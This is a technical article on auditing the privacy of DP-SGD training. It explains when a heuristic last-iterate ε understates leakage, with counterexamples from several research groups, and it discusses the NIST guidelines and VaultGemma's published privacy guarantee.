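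The heuristic formula gives the same ε with and without the filter because T, q and σ are the same, so it can't be used to predict the ε an attack will measure, even if it is a reliable ceiling. Annamalai and De Cristofaro's results show that the starting point also affects the measured ε without changing the formula's, and the choice of example does too. In a version of MNIST with colored digits, Modi and colleagues measured an ε of 1.15 for a canary from a minority group and 0.04 for one from the majority, both with ordinary DP-SGD. The filter also removed minority examples more often, and when minorities made up 0.5% of each class, it removed all of them.

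Filtering also breaks a step in the proof of Theorem 1. If the canary is one of the five dropped examples, an example that would otherwise have been dropped stays in training, so the contributions of the other examples depend on whether the canary was present. In principle, this could make the canary easier to detect.

Modi and colleagues demonstrated a related danger with a gradient-space attack on groups of canaries. They inserted 500 canary gradients in one direction and 600 slightly shorter ones in the opposite direction, so that the two groups canceled out. The filter removed the longer gradients, which left the shorter ones unopposed and raised the empirical ε for the whole set from 4.43 to 27.26. These figures measure the combined effect of 1,100 canaries, so they don't contradict the proved ε of 10 for a single example. Modi and colleagues could not reproduce the attack with ordinary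 training inputs because they could not control the gradients' lengths closely enough.

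## When does the heuristic understate the leakage, and can it stand in for a proof?

Steinke and colleagues also constructed training problems in which the final model leaks more than the heuristic ε. In each, the updates depend on the current model, which changes how well the noise added later hides the canary's earlier effect. The error is a few percent in some cases and as large as the whole gap between the heuristic ε and the standard ε in others.

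### A regularizer that shrinks the model

The mildest case adds a quadratic regularizer, ½αm², to a linear loss, where m is a model with one parameter. DP-SGD does not clip the regularizer's gradient, αm, because the regularizer does not depend on the data. With a step size of 1, each update therefore multiplies the current model by 1 − α and then adds the new noisy sum. Many developers use this method with a small α, and call it weight decay.

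At α = 1, each update erases the previous model, so the last iterate is the noisy sum from the final step and leaks as much as a single step of training. The heuristic can understate this leakage because its estimate can fall as steps are added. With q = 0.01, σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the heuristic ε for a run of 10 steps is 1.1, but the true ε with the α = 1 regularizer is 4.3, the same as for one step. Steinke and colleagues therefore compare the other quadratic cases with the largest heuristic ε for any run of T steps or fewer. That maximum covers both α = 0, the ordinary linear case, and α = 1.

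One might expect the worst case to lie at one of these two ends. For any α, the attacker has to tell apart

P = Σ_t (1 − α)^(T−t) · B_t + N(0, s²) and Q = N(0, s²), with s² = σ² · Σ_t (1 − α)^(2(T−t)),

where B_t is 1 if the canary was in batch t and 0 otherwise. At T = 3, q = 0.1, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ε is 2.222 with no shrinkage and 2.182 with full shrinkage. Halfway, at α = ½, it is at least 2.274.

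The reason is that partial shrinkage weakens both the noise and the signal from earlier steps, so a recent appearance of the canary stands out more and an earlier one still adds to it. At α = ½, the three steps have weights of ¼, ½ and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.15. A canary that appears only in the last batch shifts the result by 0.87 standard deviations, compared with 0.58 for a single appearance without shrinkage. If the canary is in the last two batches, the shift is 1.31 standard deviations, whereas with full shrinkage it is never more than 1.

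The value of 2.274 is only 2.3% above the heuristic's maximum. Steinke and colleagues repeated the comparison at α = ½ for many combinations of T, q and σ. In most of them the heuristic gave the higher figure, and in the rest it was exceeded by at most 3%. They take this as evidence that the heuristic is a good approximation for many convex losses. The evidence is modest because the sweep covers one family of one-parameter problems, although halving the model at every step is far more drastic than ordinary weight decay.

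### Models that keep a record of every step

Much larger errors are possible if the regularizer can be any function, even a discontinuous one, because its gradient can then move the model anywhere. Steinke and colleagues choose a regularizer that treats the parameters as a row of storage slots. At each step it moves each value to the next slot, multiplies it by a large constant v, and empties slot 1. The canary's gradient is 1 in slot 1 and 0 elsewhere, and every other example has a gradient of zero. At the end of training, slot 1 contains the noisy sum from the last step, slot 2 the one from the step before, and so on back to the first step.

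The regularizer magnifies the old values because DP-SGD adds fresh noise to every slot at every step. An attacker who divides slot i by v^(i−1) recovers the original noisy sum with a noise variance of at most σ²/(1 − v⁻²). For v = 10, that is about 1% more than in the original step. The attacker therefore learns almost everything the full sequence of models would reveal, and the standard ε is nearly tight. At σ = 0.5, q = 0.01 and T = 2,500, the true ε would be close to 23, while the heuristic ε is 5.4. This exact example could not run on ordinary hardware, because the oldest value would grow by a factor of 10^2,499, but it still falls under a definition that covers every loss function.

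Both constructions work because DP-SGD does not clip the regularizer. The last counterexample has no regularizer and uses the other training examples instead. Clipping limits each example's gradient, but a large batch can still move the model much further than the noise does. The canary's gradient changes with the number of steps completed, so each step leaves a separate trace in the parameters. The other examples are maliciously chosen to keep the noise from corrupting those traces. An attack on the final model alone then gave an empirical ε that matched the standard ε.

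Annamalai reached the same conclusion independently in *It's Our Loss*, with a loss that needs only one parameter. An attacker who sees every step does not have to remember all the noisy sums. The best test computes a score for each sum v,

L(v) = ln( 1 − q + q · exp((2v − 1)/(2σ²)) ),

and adds up the scores. A linear loss adds up the sums themselves, which loses information. At q = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, a sum of 2 is about 26 times as strong a piece of evidence as a sum of 1, but in the linear total it counts only twice as much.

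Annamalai's loss function keeps a running score in the model during training. At each step, the gradient function reads the old score from the model, computes the score of the newest noisy sum, adds it to the total and removes the raw value. It stores the total in the tens and higher digits, where noise of ordinary size can't change it. Each example contributes a share of this update small enough to avoid clipping, and the shares across the batch add up to the full update.

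That method needs a very large dataset. Annamalai used 10 billion records with the value 0 and one canary with the value 1. At q = 0.01, the batch size is then about 100 million and varies by only about 0.01%, so the shares add up to almost exactly the intended change. Over 10,000 training runs, the empirical ε matched the standard ε at 1, 2, 4 and 10, both for 100 steps at q = 0.1 and for 1,024 steps at q = 0.01. The estimates have no confidence intervals, and some came out slightly above the proved limit, as Annamalai expected. Annamalai leaves open whether the losses developers use in practice have a property that rules out this behavior.

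### When batches are small

In *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, Tudor Cebere, Aurélien Bellet and Nicolas Papernot examined when hiding the intermediate models helps. They found no benefit when the canary's gradient enters every step, which agrees with the heuristic. They then studied a canary that enters only the first step, followed by up to 24 steps without it.

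With a linear loss, the canary's effect in this experiment would fade in proportion to 1/√T as noise accumulates. The auditors instead let the attacker design the loss. After the first step, the best test for the canary's presence is whether the model is above or below ½, in units of the clipping length. The attacker gives every later batch the largest gradient that clipping allows, in one direction if the model is above ½ and the opposite direction if it is below. A small initial difference then affects every later update.

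The outcome depended on the batch size relative to the noise. With large batches, the attack on the final model was as strong as an attack right after the first step, so hiding the later models gave no protection. With small batches and more noise, the leakage fell at first, then levelled off above zero, so even here a linear calculation would eventually understate the leakage for the worst-case loss. Cebere and colleagues point out that Annamalai's construction implicitly assumes large batches and so misses the possible benefit of small ones.

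It's less clear that anything similar could happen in a real network. Cebere and colleagues cite Feng and Tramèr's work on privacy backdoors, in which a malicious architecture and starting weights make a chosen input produce gradients almost entirely along one parameter throughout training. An ordinary input would then reproduce the constant canary gradient of the linear case. To exceed the heuristic, the input would also have to redirect the gradients of the genuine examples, and Cebere and colleagues think it unlikely to do so as strongly as their worst-case loss does.

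### The argument over unproved figures

Steinke and colleagues accept that the heuristic can fail, but describe the severe counterexamples as contrived. Nobody trains with a regularizer that shifts parameters along a row, and an attacker rarely controls the rest of the dataset. They present the heuristic as a complement to proofs and argue that it is most useful when the standard ε is too large to justify. A developer who releases a model with a standard ε of 26 already believes, without proof, that the real leakage is much lower. With the heuristic, the developer can base that belief on a stated assumption and give a leakage estimate that an audit could contradict.

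The objection is that differential privacy is valuable because it doesn't depend on such beliefs. It protects even the most exposed example, even against attacks nobody has invented yet, whereas an audit covers only the attacks the auditor tried. The heuristic covers every attack on a linear problem, but its extension to neural networks rests on audits. This matters most for open models, because a developer who discovers a better attack after release can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

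Earlier empirical privacy claims lend the objection some support. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) re-examined five defenses whose designers had relied on attack results instead of proofs. They adapted their attacks to each defense, targeted the most vulnerable examples, and measured about ten times as much leakage as the original evaluations had.

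Part of the problem was averaging, which Aerni and colleagues illustrate with a "defense" that reveals whether one particular person was in the training data and protects everyone else. Averaged over a dataset of 50,000 people, an attack's detection rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most 0.002 percentage points, so the defense looks almost perfect even though that one person has no privacy. The other problem was that the evaluators used weak attacks, which they had not adapted to the defense they were testing.

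The heuristic avoids the averaging error because Theorem 1 assumes a canary with the largest possible gradient and an attacker who knows every other example. Weak attacks are a bigger problem for it, since the audits that support it may have missed stronger attacks.

The same study also gives a good reason to clip and add noise even when the proven guarantee is weak. Aerni and colleagues tuned DP-SGD for high accuracy on CIFAR-10, with so little noise that the proved ε was meaningless, and it protected the most vulnerable examples better than any of the five defenses at similar accuracy. They call this a perfectly reasonable empirical defense and note that some deployments have an ε of around 50. Their result doesn't establish how much leakage remains, which is what the heuristic ε is meant to estimate.

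A more recent proposal, *Pre-registered empirical privacy for DP model releases* (2026), addresses a different weakness of attack results. A publisher who has not committed to a test in advance can choose one that gives a flattering result ("protocol shopping"). The heuristic leaves less room for this because it is a fixed formula. A publisher could still report either the value at T or the larger maximum over shorter runs. In the 10-step example above, that choice changes ε from 1.1 to 4.3.

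### Planning a training run

Whether the heuristic is appropriate depends on how it is used. Before training, a developer may want to compare hundreds of combinations of batch size, noise and run length, and auditing each one would take far too much computation. An error in the heuristic at this stage wastes some computation or leads to a poor choice of settings, but the developer can still calculate the standard ε and audit the finished model before releasing it.

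The main danger is that tuning settings to minimize the heuristic ε will favor those where the formula falls for reasons that may not apply to a real network, such as the dip after the first few steps. Using the maximum over shorter runs removes the error caused by the dip, but it does not help with models that keep a record of each step, where the gap between the two analyses is widest at low σ. A developer can limit that risk by also setting a ceiling on the standard ε.

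### A target for research

Using the heuristic as a research target does little harm, even though it is unproved. If an audit of an ordinary network finds more leakage than the heuristic predicts, it has revealed a kind of leakage that the linear model omits. Proving an upper bound that matches the heuristic would explain why audits of the last iterate find so little leakage.

The counterexamples show that such a theorem can't apply to all losses, and that even for a quadratic regularizer it would have to allow an error of a few percent. For deep networks, it would need a condition that limits how much the canary's early effect can change other examples' gradients. Clipping alone does not provide that limit, because it bounds each example's gradient separately, and the gradients in a large batch can still all shift in the same direction.

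### Making a public privacy claim

People in the training data are expected to rely on the number in a public claim, but they usually can't check it. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives advice on how to assess such claims. In the 2023 draft, Near and Darais explain that ε alone is not enough, because two guarantees with the same ε are not directly comparable if they have different δ or protect different units, such as a single record or everything about a person. They also treat the threat model, the assumptions about who is trustworthy and who is malicious, as a separate matter to examine. NIST describes the changes in the final version as improvements in clarity and precision.

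These guidelines concern differential privacy guarantees, and the heuristic ε of a neural network isn't one. Heuristic and proved values use the same symbol and scale, so a reader who sees "ε = 6" without an explanation will assume it has been proved. The 2026 proposal on pre-registration asks for even more detail about proved values: the unit of privacy, the definition of neighboring datasets, the accounting method and which parts of training the guarantee covers. The accounting method would show whether a figure came from composition or from a linear approximation.

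Google's VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, is a major release with a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, computed this standard ε with Google's open-source accounting library. Google released only the final weights, so VaultGemma is the kind of model the heuristic was designed for. Two of the heuristic's coauthors, Borja Balle and Christopher Choquette-Choo, also worked on VaultGemma.

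The heuristic would have given VaultGemma a much smaller ε than the proved guarantee. Training took 100,000 steps with a σ of about 0.614 and an expected batch of 517,989 sequences. If the dataset's 13 trillion tokens make up about 13 billion sequences, q is roughly 0.00004, and Theorem 1 gives an ε of about 0.1. Leaving δ aside, one sequence can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to 7.4 under the proved guarantee, but only by about 1.1 with an ε of 0.1. VaultGemma's batches are also very large relative to its noise, and Cebere and colleagues found that in this regime a worst-case loss can remove all the benefit of hiding the intermediate models. No theorem rules out that VaultGemma's actual loss behaves this way, though nothing suggests that it does.

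Sinha and colleagues report an empirical test alongside the guarantee and keep the two separate. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training excerpts and checked whether it reproduced the next 50, exactly or with up to 10% of the text changed. They detected no memorization, while every earlier Gemma model in the comparison showed some. This test measures whether the model repeats its training text, but an attacker can often tell that a sequence was in the data without getting the model to repeat it.

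Even with a proved ε, the protection depends on what counts as one unit of data. VaultGemma's guarantee has an ε of 2 per sequence and treats repeated sequences as separate units, but the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. For seven copies of one sequence, the general rule for groups gives an ε of 14, with a larger δ. Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* page states the guarantee, but it also describes the training as a way to "prevent memorization and leaking of training data examples", which is more than an ε of 2 per sequence can guarantee.

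Some published figures have a more basic flaw because they report an ε that assumes independent random sampling when the data was shuffled into batches. *Scalable DP-SGD*, by Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, questions this common practice and shows that the true ε can be substantially higher. The heuristic relies on the same sampling assumption, so using it instead would not solve the problem. VaultGemma's developers avoided the mismatch by sampling each sequence independently and padding or cutting the batches to a fixed size. Their accounting follows the method Chua and colleagues developed for this procedure.
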